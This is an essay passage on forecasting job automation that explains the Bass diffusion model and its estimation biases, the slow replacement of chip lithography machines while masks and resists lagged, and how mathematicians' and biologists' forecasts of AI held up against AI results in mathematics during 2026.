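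### Pride, interests and public statements

People who spend years learning a skill often treat it as part of who they are. Accepting that a machine will soon have the skill then means accepting that those years may count for less. The programmers of the 1950s and Lee Sedol both took this kind of pride in their work. Such pride could make a distant date for automation seem more plausible than the evidence justifies, even to an honest forecaster.

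AI researchers can take pride in predicting that machines will soon drive trucks and perform surgery, because it reflects well on their field. Predicting that machines will soon do AI research also reflects well on the field, but it can hurt their pride by implying that the field may no longer need them. This could explain why researchers in the 2016 survey gave early dates for other people's work and late dates for their own. Knowing how difficult research is could also explain it, and the survey cannot show which explanation is right.

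Financial interests affect what people say as well as what they believe. A translator has a reason to understate what machines can do when talking to a client, and to overstate it when asking a government to protect her trade. Her public statements may therefore be poor evidence of what she expects.

AI researchers' answers were probably sincere, because Grace and colleagues kept the 2016 answers confidential and the team behind the 2023 survey promised to anonymise theirs. Respondents could not win clients or impress colleagues by giving a late date for the automation of AI research. If pride affected the dates, it probably did so by changing what respondents believed. The workers Pew surveyed had less privacy because they spoke to an interviewer by telephone, and some may have wanted to sound secure in their jobs.

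People's actions are not an easy guide to their beliefs either. Digital Watch reports that in the YouGov survey, many workers knew that AI was advancing but had little motivation to learn new skills immediately, and 55 percent of British workers had received no AI training. That could mean that they did not expect AI to affect them. But training also depends on employers. In Berman and colleagues' survey, 79 percent of people whose managers supported AI used it, against 34 percent of those whose managers did not. A worker who has not prepared may expect the change but have no means of preparing.

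Anthropic's reports allow a rare comparison of its public and private statements. In August 2026 the company wrote in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that Anthropic showed to METR. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but it still considered a speed-up of more than two plausible.

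The public sentence matched the company's best estimate but left out the doubt. Companies have reasons to choose firm wording that do not apply to a researcher filling in a confidential survey. A higher figure might have alarmed regulators more, but it might also have pleased investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR calculated from the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

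## How a trade takes up a new method: the Bass model

Besides rating their own skill highly, practitioners often feel safe because few of their colleagues use the new method yet. But the number of users in the early years is poor evidence of how many there will eventually be. The standard tool for studying this is the Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass introduced in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). He tested it on past sales of eleven long-lasting household goods, where it predicted the size and date of the sales peak well, and then used it to forecast sales of colour televisions. According to *Diffusion of New Products*, the same pattern has recurred across many products and countries. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026) surveys the many later models of the same type.

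### One assumption

Bass assumed that people who have not yet adopted a product become likelier to do so as more of the others adopt it. Let F be the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t. The rest then adopt at a yearly rate of

p + qF

The coefficient p is the rate at which people adopt independently, for instance after seeing an advertisement, and q measures how strongly earlier adopters influence everyone else. If p is 0.03 and q is 0.38, people who have not yet adopted do so at a rate of 3 percent a year at launch and 22 percent a year once half the market has adopted.

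Only the people who have not adopted can still do so, and they make up 1 − F of the total. Multiplying their share by their rate of adoption gives the growth of F:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The first factor rises as more people adopt the method, and the second falls as fewer people are left to adopt it. Growth is therefore slow at first, then fast, then slow again.

To find F itself, put everything containing F on one side, so that dF / [(p + qF)(1 − F)] = dt. The fraction splits into two simpler ones:

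1 / [(p + qF)(1 − F)] = [q/(p + qF) + 1/(1 − F)] / (p + q)

Integrating from launch, when F = 0, gives

ln[(p + qF)/(1 − F)] − ln p = (p + q)t

and solving for F gives the closed formula:

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p+q)t))

The number of adopters at any date is m × F(t), where m is the ceiling, the total number of people who will ever adopt, and F(t) is the share of those people who have adopted by that date. If only a fifth of translators will ever use a program, F reaches 100 percent when that fifth has adopted it.

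The textbook chapter *Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model* works through the same steps and derives the date at which adoption is fastest, ln(q/p)/(p + q). The share who have adopted by then is (1 − p/q)/2, which is just under half when p is much smaller than q. If p is larger than q, sales are highest at launch and decline from then on. *The Bass Model*, by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, gives this as the pattern of blockbuster films.

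### Why a slow start is weak evidence

The most commonly cited average values are p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, from Sultan, Farley and Lehmann's 1990 review of published estimates, which Albers (2004) describes in *Forecasting the Diffusion of an Innovation Prior to Launch*. The first column below uses these values for a trade in which everyone eventually adopts. The other two columns change p or the ceiling but keep q at 0.38.

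| Years since launch | p = 0.03, everyone eventually adopts | p = 0.005, everyone eventually adopts | p = 0.03, only 18% ever adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 9% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 15% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 33% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 81% | 37% | 15% |
| 15 | 97% | 81% | 17% |
| Eventually | 100% | 100% | 18% |

With the average values, adoption grows fastest just after year six, when about 11 percent of the trade adopts per year. About a fifth of adopters take up the method independently, and the rest do so through the influence of earlier adopters. Actual trades can adopt much faster. American surgeons were doing about 80 percent of gallbladder removals by keyhole surgery within roughly three years of the 1989 demonstrations.

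Reducing p from 0.03 to 0.005 makes the start look hopeless, with under 3 percent of the trade using the method after three years. The whole trade still adopts it eventually, but reaches 81 percent five years later than it would with the higher p, only because imitation takes longer to build up when there are fewer independent adopters. A low p can be a sign of a difficult product. *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999) found that consumer products that took longer to get from development to launch had a lower p and a later sales peak.

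The last two columns are identical for the first three years, but in one the method takes over the trade, and in the other more than four-fifths of practitioners never use it. A practitioner who sees 2.7 percent of her colleagues using a tool after three years cannot tell from that record which course adoption will follow.

Algebra explains why. If N is the number of people who have adopted so far, the number adopting per year is

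pm + (q − p)N − (q/m)N²

While N is small, the last term is tiny because it depends on N². Three years into the slow takeover, it reduces new adoptions by only about 2 percent, which ordinary variation in sales would hide. Early data therefore give fairly good estimates of pm and q − p, but not of the ceiling m, because a large m with a small p gives nearly the same product as a small m with a large p. The limit of a performance curve is hard to see early on for much the same reason.

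*The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (Baek, Farias and colleagues, 2020) proves that when p is low, a forecaster cannot hope to predict the eventual number of adopters until at least two-thirds of the way to the date of fastest adoption. Data on products sold by Amazon supported this result. In the slow takeover above, adoption is fastest a little after year eleven, so the forecaster would have to wait at least about seven and a half years, by which time 18 percent of the trade would have adopted the method. She would not know in advance when the peak was coming, so she could not be sure that she had waited long enough.

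### Errors in fitted curves

Forecasters usually fit the model by using a computer to find the values of p, q and m that best match the sales record. Lilien and colleagues note that this takes as few as four observations. The computer will return a value for the ceiling, m, even when the data contain almost no information about it.

Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, showed that estimates of this ceiling tend to be too low. In published studies, the estimate was often close to the number of people who had already adopted by the last year of data. They refitted the model to twelve innovations, adding later observations step by step. On average, each 10 percent increase in the number of adopters observed raised the estimated ceiling by about 5 percent, lowered q by about 10 percent and raised p by about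 15 percent. If that relationship held while adoption doubled, the estimated ceiling would rise by some 40 percent, even though the true ceiling had stayed the same.

The drift in the estimates for the twelve innovations could come from the fitting method or from the Bass model describing those innovations badly. To separate the two explanations, Van den Bulte and Lilien also fitted the model to artificial data generated from it, with random noise added, and the estimates drifted by about the same amounts. In conditions like those of real marketing forecasts, the estimated ceiling and p could each be 20 percent too low, and q 30 percent too high. The errors grew with more noise, fewer observations, and adoption further below the true ceiling. A new technology in a trade that keeps poor records is likely to have all three problems.

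An error of 20 percent would not matter much to a practitioner who wants to know whether a machine will take a tenth of her trade's work or most of it. But that figure holds only if the Bass model is exactly right and the ceiling never moves; otherwise the error can be much larger. The direction of the error also matters, because an estimate of the ceiling that is too low and close to present use makes the spread look nearly finished, which a complacent practitioner would like to believe.

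Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that the direction of this drift depends on the shape of the true curve. A keen minority adopts some products quickly, followed by a longer tail of late adopters than the Bass model allows. For these products, the estimates of the ceiling and p fell and q rose as data accumulated, so the early ceiling had been too high. For products with the opposite shape, the ceiling and p rose and q fell, as Van den Bulte and Lilien had found. Someone with only the first few years of data cannot yet see the tail, and so does not know which correction to make.

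Trying to fix this with a more flexible formula can make matters worse, because the extra parameters must be estimated from the same few observations. Bemmaor and Lee tried a formula that allows for differences in people's readiness to buy. On real data, it forecast better than the Bass model one period ahead, but its accuracy fell faster at two and three periods, and its estimates drifted more. Van den Bulte and Lilien had also found that adding parameters increased the drift.

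Forecasters may not notice any of this, because the usual calculations also overstate how certain the estimates are. *On the Econometrics of the Bass Diffusion Model* (Boswijk and Franses, 2005) showed that the ordinary test of whether an estimate differs from zero is unreliable for this model. In the paper's simulations, the two standard ways of fitting the model seriously overstated the precision of the results, and some estimates were substantially biased. Twelve data series on the spread of compact discs showed the same kind of bias. The paper's own version of the model, which lets sales fluctuate by different amounts at different stages and pulls them back towards a long-run path, forecast more accurately.

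More frequent data help a little. Forecasters often use yearly figures, which give them only a handful of data points, and monthly figures would give them twelve times as many. But monthly sales of many products jump at Christmas. Peers, Fok and Franses (2010), in *Modeling Seasonality in New Product Diffusion*, found that ignoring seasonal changes does no harm when the data cover a product's whole spread, but biases both estimates and forecasts when they cover only part of it.

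### A ceiling that moves

The basic Bass model assumes a constant ceiling, so it treats a product as appealing to the same people in year ten as in year one. Lilien and colleagues list this among the model's main assumptions. It is the worst problem for anyone studying a replacement technology, and better statistics cannot solve it. Compilers, AlphaGo and internet video all got much better after they first appeared, and as a technology improves, people who had no use for it become possible users. A ceiling estimated from the people who watched short video clips online in 2002 would have left out everyone who wanted feature films.

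Albers describes how T-Mobile of Germany set its ceiling for mobile phones too low before sales began. It thought the market was limited to business people who were short of time on their travels, but millions of teenagers later bought phones, partly for entertainment. The forecast was wrong because the company had in mind a particular kind of phone and a particular use for it. Even an accurate estimate of how quickly business travellers would copy one another would not have corrected it.

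Prices can also move the ceiling, and some evidence suggests they do so abruptly. In the Bass model, the number of new adopters can grow by at most e^(q−p) − 1 a year, which is 42 percent at the average values. Golder and Tellis (1997), in *Will It Ever Fly?*, found that sales of really new household goods typically jumped early in their history, by more than 400 percent on average. Many managers they spoke to did not know that most successful products had such a takeoff, and tended to forecast growth in a straight line. According to *Take-off Disruption*, a set of course notes on the study, the jump came after six years on average, when 1.7 percent of the market had bought the product and its price had fallen since launch. These figures cover only products that did take off, yet five years of slow sales would have supported calling a typical one a failure.

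The generalized Bass model lets price and advertising affect the rate of adoption. In Lilien and colleagues' formula, a price cut multiplies the adoption rate, but everyone who adopts would have done so anyway, only later. This formula suits a discount on a finished product better than a machine that becomes affordable to a new class of customer. Other versions let the ceiling on adopters depend on price, but the forecaster then has to predict the price.

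Norton and Bass (1987), in *A Diffusion Theory Model of Adoption and Substitution for Successive Generations*, modeled improvement in a technology by treating each version as a separate product with its own Bass curve and ceiling. A new generation attracts customers who had no use for the old one and gradually takes over the old one's users. Norton and Bass estimated the model on part of the sales record and used it to project later shipments.

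For example, suppose the first version of a tool suits 20 percent of a trade, and a second version, launched five years later, suits another 60 percent. Both spread with the average values of p and q. After five years, 7 percent of the trade uses the tool, and a forecaster who fitted the first curve perfectly would expect use to level off at 20 percent. Instead, use reaches 36 percent after ten years, 68 percent after fifteen, and eventually 80 percent. Her estimate of the ceiling was right for the first version, but the trade's eventual level of use is four times higher. She made the same mistake about the number of users that the Go professionals made about strength of play.

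Norton and Bass's model needs sales figures for each generation, so it cannot be used to estimate the ceiling of a version that nobody has launched. It also counts people who choose a new generation over an old one without separating those who owned the old one from those who skipped it. *A Generalized Norton–Bass Model for Multigeneration Diffusion* points this out and separates the two groups. The difference can be important in a trade because practitioners who tried an early version and disliked it, unlike those who skipped it, may have learned something that makes the next version easier to use, or may have decided never to try again.

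### Waiting for the rest of the system

A new method can also spread slowly, even when people know it is better than the old one, because something it depends on is not ready. Economists call such things complements. Even an electric car with an excellent battery needs somewhere to charge. Adner and Kapoor (2016), in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, studied the effect of complements on the machines that print circuits onto silicon chips. These machines shine light or another form of energy through a patterned mask onto a wafer coated with a sensitive chemical called a resist, so chipmakers need masks and resists that work with each machine.

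Ten new generations of these machines went on sale between 1972 and 2009. Customers wanted fine detail most, and each new generation could print finer detail at launch than the one that led the market, so it was already past the crossing point on that measure. Customers were also well informed about each new machine. Yet new generations took anywhere from about three years to eleven or more to outsell the old one, and some never did.

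Adner and Kapoor explained the differences by whether a new generation needed new masks and resists, and by how much the old generation improved after the new one's launch. They judged the first by counting articles about mask and resist problems in the industry's leading journal.

| | Old machines improved little | Old machines improved a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Existing masks and resists worked | 4 cases, about 3 years on average | 1 case, 7 years |
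| New masks and resists needed | 2 cases, neither displaced the old machines | 3 cases, more than 11 years on average |

One of the slowest generations used ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 248 nanometres. It went on sale in 1988, but no existing resist worked well with that light, and chemists needed several years to develop one. The number of conference papers on the problem peaked in 1994, and sales took off as that number fell. Meanwhile, a new type of mask reduced the smallest feature the older machines could print from 500 nanometres to 350. The new generation took eleven years to become dominant.

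A new method's delay can also help the old method directly. When it became clear in the 1990s that the next generation of machines would be late, the industry moved research money into improving the 248-nanometre machines. By 2001 these could print features about half the size that planners in 1991 had expected to be their limit. In another case, research on lenses for a generation that never caught on improved the lenses of the machines it was supposed to replace. In both cases the established method gained from its rival's difficulties, whereas the sailing-ship effect described earlier is a response to a rival's strength.

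The evidence comes from ten cases in one industry, and one of the two measures is questionable. Adner and Kapoor recorded how much the old machines improved, not how much they could have improved. A generation that stays in use longer has more time to get better, so slow replacement may have caused some of the improvement, as well as improvement slowing replacement. They argue this is unlikely to be a serious problem, because the 32 industry specialists they interviewed agreed about which technical obstacles had limited the old machines. The finding that missing complements delayed adoption is firmer, since the timing of the resist problem fits the timing of sales.

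Chipmakers were slow to buy the 248-nanometre machines because they were waiting for a chemical the machines needed. A Bass curve fitted to the first five years of sales would have had a low p, a low ceiling or both, and a forecaster might have concluded that few chipmakers were interested. The model's two coefficients describe how fast people adopt, and the labels "independent" and "imitation" are an interpretation that sales figures cannot confirm. Adner and Kapoor remark that studies of adoption mostly assume the technology does not change, while studies of technology tend to assume that the better product wins automatically.

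Practitioners know the surroundings of their work well enough to notice which complements a new technology needs but still lacks, and that knowledge can support a fairly firm forecast that nothing will change soon. Adner and Kapoor reason this way about hydrogen fuel cell cars, which could not threaten petrol cars until there was somewhere to fill them, however good the cells became. They could not say when filling stations would be available. If the old method has little room left to improve, they expect replacement to be quick once the last complement arrives, so a long quiet period does not mean the transition will be gradual.

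### What an early curve is good for

Forecasters can test a Bass model of a young technology on data they held back from the fitting. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) did this for household solar panels, comparing five models on held-back quarters. The Bass model did worst, with an average error of 47 percent. The best model, with an error of 16 percent, represented each household's choice between installing panels now and waiting. The paper attributes the Bass model's poor result to adoption still being too early to show the S-shape. The model's fitted coefficients put the peak about 24 years after the start of the record, but a few years of data could provide very little evidence for that date.

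Rodriguez and Kucsma (2024) defend the model in *On the Use of the Bass Model for Forecasting Pecuniary Damages*, where they simulated a product spreading through a network of 100 members. They fitted the Bass model and a straight line to the first five observations and used each to forecast the next twenty. The straight line's typical error was about seven times as large as the Bass model's. But the simulated product spread by people influencing one another, as the Bass model assumes, and the comparison used a single simulated record. The result shows that the model is much better than a straight line when its assumptions are roughly true, which matters because many managers forecast with straight lines.

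An early adoption curve is more useful for forecasting the next year or two than the distant future. In the table above, the trade where everyone would eventually adopt the method was at 7 percent after five years and 37 percent after ten. The trade where 18 percent would eventually adopt it was at 6 percent after five years and 15 percent after ten. A fit to the first three years would have given a reasonable forecast for year five in either trade.

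Even a curve that follows the whole growth phase can fail soon after that phase ends. Albers rebuilt the sales curves of 36 past products from a few facts about each one's actual peak. For home computers, his curve accounted for 99.7 percent of the variation in sales up to the peak, but over the whole record it did worse than a flat line at average sales. The curve for colour television failed in a similar way. He recommends his method only for the period up to the peak, and it needs a peak to work from, either the product's own or a similar product's.

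Before there are any data on a new product, forecasters usually borrow the values of p and q from similar products, which introduces a selection effect. Lilien and colleagues warn that the published values describe innovations that succeeded, and that little is known about the sales of those that failed. A forecaster who gives a new tool the average values therefore assumes that it will spread and predicts only when. Forecasters of AI have little else to borrow, since *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) found only a limited number of quantitative models of how AI spreads.

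Lilien and colleagues advise forecasters to set the ceiling separately, for instance from a survey of whether people intend to buy in the long run, and to use the sales data only to estimate p and q. In a trade under threat, that would mean asking practitioners whether they will ever use the machine, and they would probably answer with the current version in mind. Albers doubts that such surveys work for really new products, because people cannot imagine what the product may become. A better ceiling would come from estimating which tasks the technology will be able to do, at what price, and with which complements in place. An adoption forecast for an improving technology can therefore be no better than the forecast of its abilities.

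## AI capability forecasts by mathematicians, biologists and AI researchers

Mathematicians, AI researchers and professional forecasters have made several forecasts about mathematics that name both a task and a date, and events in 2026 tested most of them. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in discrete geometry. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. In October the company released solutions to more than 700 other open problems (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026, *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed that had been open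 since 1859.

Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis are two of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each. Before 2026 mathematicians had solved only one.

### Two forecasts from 2023

In the October 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers expected two mathematical research tasks to take AI the longest. They gave AI an even chance of proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals within 22 years, and of solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem within 27. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came less than three years after the survey.

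The forecast error is slightly larger than it appears. The survey counted a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to, so the task became feasible some time before OpenAI announced its result. However, people contributed to that result. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that OpenAI's paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together.

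An even chance within 27 years also implies about a 7 percent chance within the first three, if the chance is the same every year. The outcome was therefore surprising, but it does not by itself prove the forecast unreasonable. There is better evidence that respondents reacted too little to what they saw. For the 32 tasks also in the 2022 survey, the average expected date moved only one year earlier between the two surveys, although ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in that time.

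In 2023 Terence Tao, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, made a shorter-range forecast that held up. He had tried GPT-4 on real problems and watched it fail, but he predicted that 2026's AI, used properly, would be "a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research", according to AI Beat (2026). In September 2024 he compared a newer OpenAI model to "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent" graduate student. By March 2026 he was regularly using ChatGPT to write code and make images for his research, according to *Terence Tao* (2026), an article by OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and so has an interest in the story.

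Tao's phrase "used properly" gave him some leeway, since many failures could be blamed on improper use. But he had clearly seen the faults of the 2023 version and expected enough of them to be fixed within three years.

### Daniel Litt's bet

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, has tested AI models for years and has a reputation for resisting hype. In March 2025 he made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI. Besiroglu (2025) sets out the terms in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper*, with Litt as the judge. The bet is on whether, by March 2030, the best AI models can write number theory papers as good as those that the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, published in 2025, without detailed mathematical guidance and with at most $100,000 of computing per paper.

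Litt offered odds of 3 to 1, so he would pay three times as much if he lost as he would collect if he won. Those odds make sense only for someone who thinks the chance of losing is below 25 percent. In February 2026, eleven months later, he wrote that he now expected to lose (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*).

Litt wrote that he had not been "correctly calibrated as to the capabilities of existing models", and that this had affected the mood of his comments more than their content. He had misjudged what models could already do, which practitioners usually judge well, and not just the pace of progress.

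Litt's interview with the research organisation Epoch AI suggests how it could happen. Models had by then reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Litt thought the hardest problems they could solve were at about that level, and doubted that they had raised mathematicians' productivity by more than a percent or two. He thought they did better in fields where writing code helps, but were "just not that good" at algebraic geometry and number theory.

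Those were fair descriptions of what a busy mathematician would get from a public model in a few attempts. But a model's mathematical ability is the best it can do with enough time and skilful use, and one person's attempts may fall far short of that. In 2025, Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried Google's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. They improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 and matched it on 36. They found the system worked better when they encouraged it with phrases like "You can do this", and did not know why, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Most mathematicians also could not use the strongest models, because the companies had not released them.

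Litt also warned against a habit that can hide progress. He thinks people often can't judge how hard a problem is until they see a proof. When a machine produces the proof, they are tempted to conclude that the problem was easy, and anyone who always does this will never find that a machine has solved a hard one.

He was more careful about the future than the bet suggests. He told Epoch AI that the main obstacle was that models could not do any task that takes a person six months. He would not be surprised if they began to do high-quality mathematical research once they could do software projects of that length. Like the best forecasts before the Lee Sedol match, his included a condition that observers could watch for.

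### A test in February 2026

Eleven mathematicians set AI a public test that month, called First Proof. They published ten lemmas, which are minor theorems used to prove a larger result, withheld their own proofs, and allowed a week for answers. When the organisers tried the models themselves, they got confident proofs of all ten, but only two were correct, and a nearly identical proof of one of those already existed. *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Howlett, 2026) concluded that AI was "not about to replace mathematicians".

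Litt had expected two or three correct solutions from public models, so by then he was judging their level well. But OpenAI worked on the problems that same week, using unreleased models and feedback from human experts. Its chief scientist thought six of its ten solutions were probably correct, although mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of them. Anyone comparing the two results could have seen that the public models were not the best available.

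Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist who helped set the test, told the New York Times that mathematics was "quite 'safe'" because he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea. Lance Fortnow, who studies the theory of computation, did not disagree, but he replied on his blog, Computational Complexity (2026), that the state of the art can change quickly. He wrote that a few months earlier he would have said AI had never proved a new theorem, and that this was no longer true.

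Three months later, OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture. This makes "safe" look like a poor conclusion to draw from Hairer's remark about new ideas, though it does not refute the remark itself, which was about AI's level in February and is hard to settle.

Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch AI, saying that mathematicians tend "to comment on current capabilities" without asking where those are heading. One exception is van Doorn, who works on the problems that Paul Erdős left behind. In 2025 he thought he was still better at mathematics than AI, but added, "who knows what it'll be in a year, two years, five years?" Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that he decided to finish his projects while they could still be his own work.

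### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns a function whose zeros, the points where it equals zero, help mathematicians estimate how common prime numbers are. It states that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove this, but had improved a related result in the attempt. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 percent of these zeros lie on the line, and the new work raised that to 67.2 percent.

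A sceptic could point to the failure to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an optimist to the size of the improvement on a problem specialists had worked on for decades. Neither could have used the result to estimate when a proof would come. The hypothesis requires every nontrivial zero to lie on the critical line, and the method that raises the proven percentage may never reach all of them, so a higher percentage is not a partial proof.

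Even after that, Tao guessed that people and AI together would prove the hypothesis around 2050. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) dates his estimate to about a month before the proof. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) quotes the reason he gave in March for expecting a long wait. Mathematicians prize problems like this one, he said, partly because they are fairly sure that a solution needs a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas.

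Tao may have been right about what a proof needed. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge says that he steered Claude towards combining two quite different ideas, and that Claude far outpaced him near the end. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Tao's knowledge of what a proof needed helped him judge how hard the problem was for people, but it was less useful for judging how long a machine would take, particularly one that has read nearly everything published on the subject.

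Alpöge's timeline of the work runs from 6 October to 16 November. He published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The next day the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis. They declared "full confidence" in it, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

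The proof is in number theory, but it does not win Besiroglu his bet. The terms require a model to work without detailed mathematical guidance, and Alpöge, an expert, guided Claude. OpenAI's October results come closer to meeting the terms, since most needed only a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report that Torres summarises. Litt has until 2030 to decide whether such work reaches the standard of the *Annals*.

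### Two Fields medallists

Jacob Tsimerman and Yu Deng, who both received Fields Medals in July 2026, gave different forecasts for their profession. At a press conference in Philadelphia, Tsimerman announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team, and the next day he told Understanding AI that AI would very shortly be "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do". At the same press conference, Deng, of the University of Chicago, said he expected AI to help mathematicians, not replace them. People would come up with theories and frameworks, and AI would fill in technical details. "The AI will get stronger, but then we'll redefine what are technical details", he said.

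Tsimerman's and Deng's forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because Tsimerman was talking about the work mathematicians do now and Deng about the work they will do once machines have taken over some of it. The history of programming after Fortran suggests that both could be right.

Past experience supports Deng's view. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg wrote in 2014 that when computers take over part of research, mathematicians reclassify that part as computation and move on. But this pattern can continue only if there is always some part that machines do worse than people. Several mathematicians told Understanding AI that this part would be building theories by inventing new definitions and frameworks. Tsimerman was unconvinced, because people had said the same about contest problems and then about research. Burnham thinks the evidence so far fits either outcome.

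Deng's forecast is also hard to test, since mathematicians can always redefine "technical details" to cover whatever machines have learned to do. Tsimerman's forecast is riskier and easier to check, and the events of the following four months fit it better than Deng's, at least for solving problems that were already stated. Tsimerman's new job gives him a financial reason to expect fast progress, but he could also have taken the job because he already expected fast progress.

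### What young mathematicians thought

Brandenberger and colleagues, three graduate students at MIT, wanted to hear from mathematicians who, unlike their established colleagues, don't have the security of a permanent job. Between 17 September and 8 October 2026, they collected anonymous answers from 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions, most of them in the United States. Asked whether the chance of staying in academic mathematics had gone up or down "over the last couple of months", 69.9 percent said down. According to DeepTech, more than three-quarters said AI had reduced their motivation to do research.

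This result is quite unlike those of the surveys in which workers expected machines to take other people's jobs. But this survey measures whether people have become less likely to stay in the field, not whether they expect machines to replace them. A student can expect mathematicians to be in demand and still leave because the work has become less enjoyable. The survey also counts a small fall in someone's chance of staying the same as a large one. The researchers shared the form by email and word of mouth and describe the survey as an informal check, not a rigorous study. Worried people may have been more likely to respond. Almost everyone replied before OpenAI's October release, and everyone before the Riemann proof, so a survey today might well find more concern.

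Among the 181 respondents who said how they paid for an AI subscription, 62 percent paid at least partly with their own money. DeepTech reports that more than half of those who used AI for research did not enjoy it and bought it mainly because they feared falling behind.

The written comments contain few firm forecasts. One respondent thought it equally plausible that AI would raise or lower demand for mathematicians. Another wrote that nobody could say what mathematics would look like in a few years. One applied mathematician, however, was "quite comfortable with betting" that AI would not replace the work of understanding several fields and applying mathematics to them in new ways.

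### Proving and understanding

Many mathematicians say that solving problems was never their whole job, and some held this view before machines started to solve them. In 1994 William Thurston, a Fields medallist, wrote that mathematicians' real work is finding ways for people to understand mathematics. He gave the example of his own early success with foliations, a topic in geometry, where he quickly proved a string of dramatic theorems but explained the ideas behind them less well. Other mathematicians left the field, and it died out. He wrote that he had thought people wanted answers, but they wanted "personal understanding" more.

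At the July congress in Philadelphia, Tao argued that mathematicians have several goals, which used to go together because solving a hard problem usually helped people understand it. He warned that mathematics was "very, very close" to a major result that a computer had verified and no human could explain. The Riemann proof, released four months later, largely fit that description. Torres reports that Alpöge released it without a paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Tao had foreseen this kind of proof, although his predicted date for the most famous example was wrong by decades.

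Litt cheerfully makes the same argument. He imagines a library that contains a proof of every theorem, with guides who can explain any of them. He writes that a mathematician there would be excited and would start asking questions and working until the answers made sense. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) of MIT apply the argument to hiring. They want departments to rely less on publications and more on talks, discussion and oral examination, which show whether someone understands the subject. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician and writer Kit Yates (2026) thinks that producing mathematics may stop being the bottleneck.

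The argument is persuasive about what mathematics is for, but less so about how many people will earn a living from it. Tsimerman thinks machines could become better than people at asking good questions and explaining the ideas behind the answers. Mathematicians also do not decide alone what a university pays for. One survey respondent imagined an administrator choosing between $2,000 of computing for a professor and a $40,000 grant for a postdoctoral researcher. Understanding AI mentions a recent White House report that recommended moving money away from "legacy" research institutions and used AI in mathematics as a case study.

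Training is also a concern, because the small, solvable problems that supervisors traditionally give students are now easy for AI. If people learn to understand theorems by proving them, a profession built on understanding may still need students to prove theorems that a machine could prove in minutes, and someone would have to pay for that.

### A virology test

Biologists have made a similar error about a skill of their own. For a 2025 study of AI and biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biology experts when AI would match a team of top virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most expected this only after 2030, but AI had already done it by the time the institute published the study.

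The error was about what models could already do, or would be able to do very soon. An expert who had read the latest models' answers to the test would have had little trouble grading them, but the forecasters were guessing the score without seeing the answers, and few biologists follow each new model's test results. Many may also have believed that troubleshooting depends on unwritten experience gained at the bench, so a model trained on text should do badly at it.

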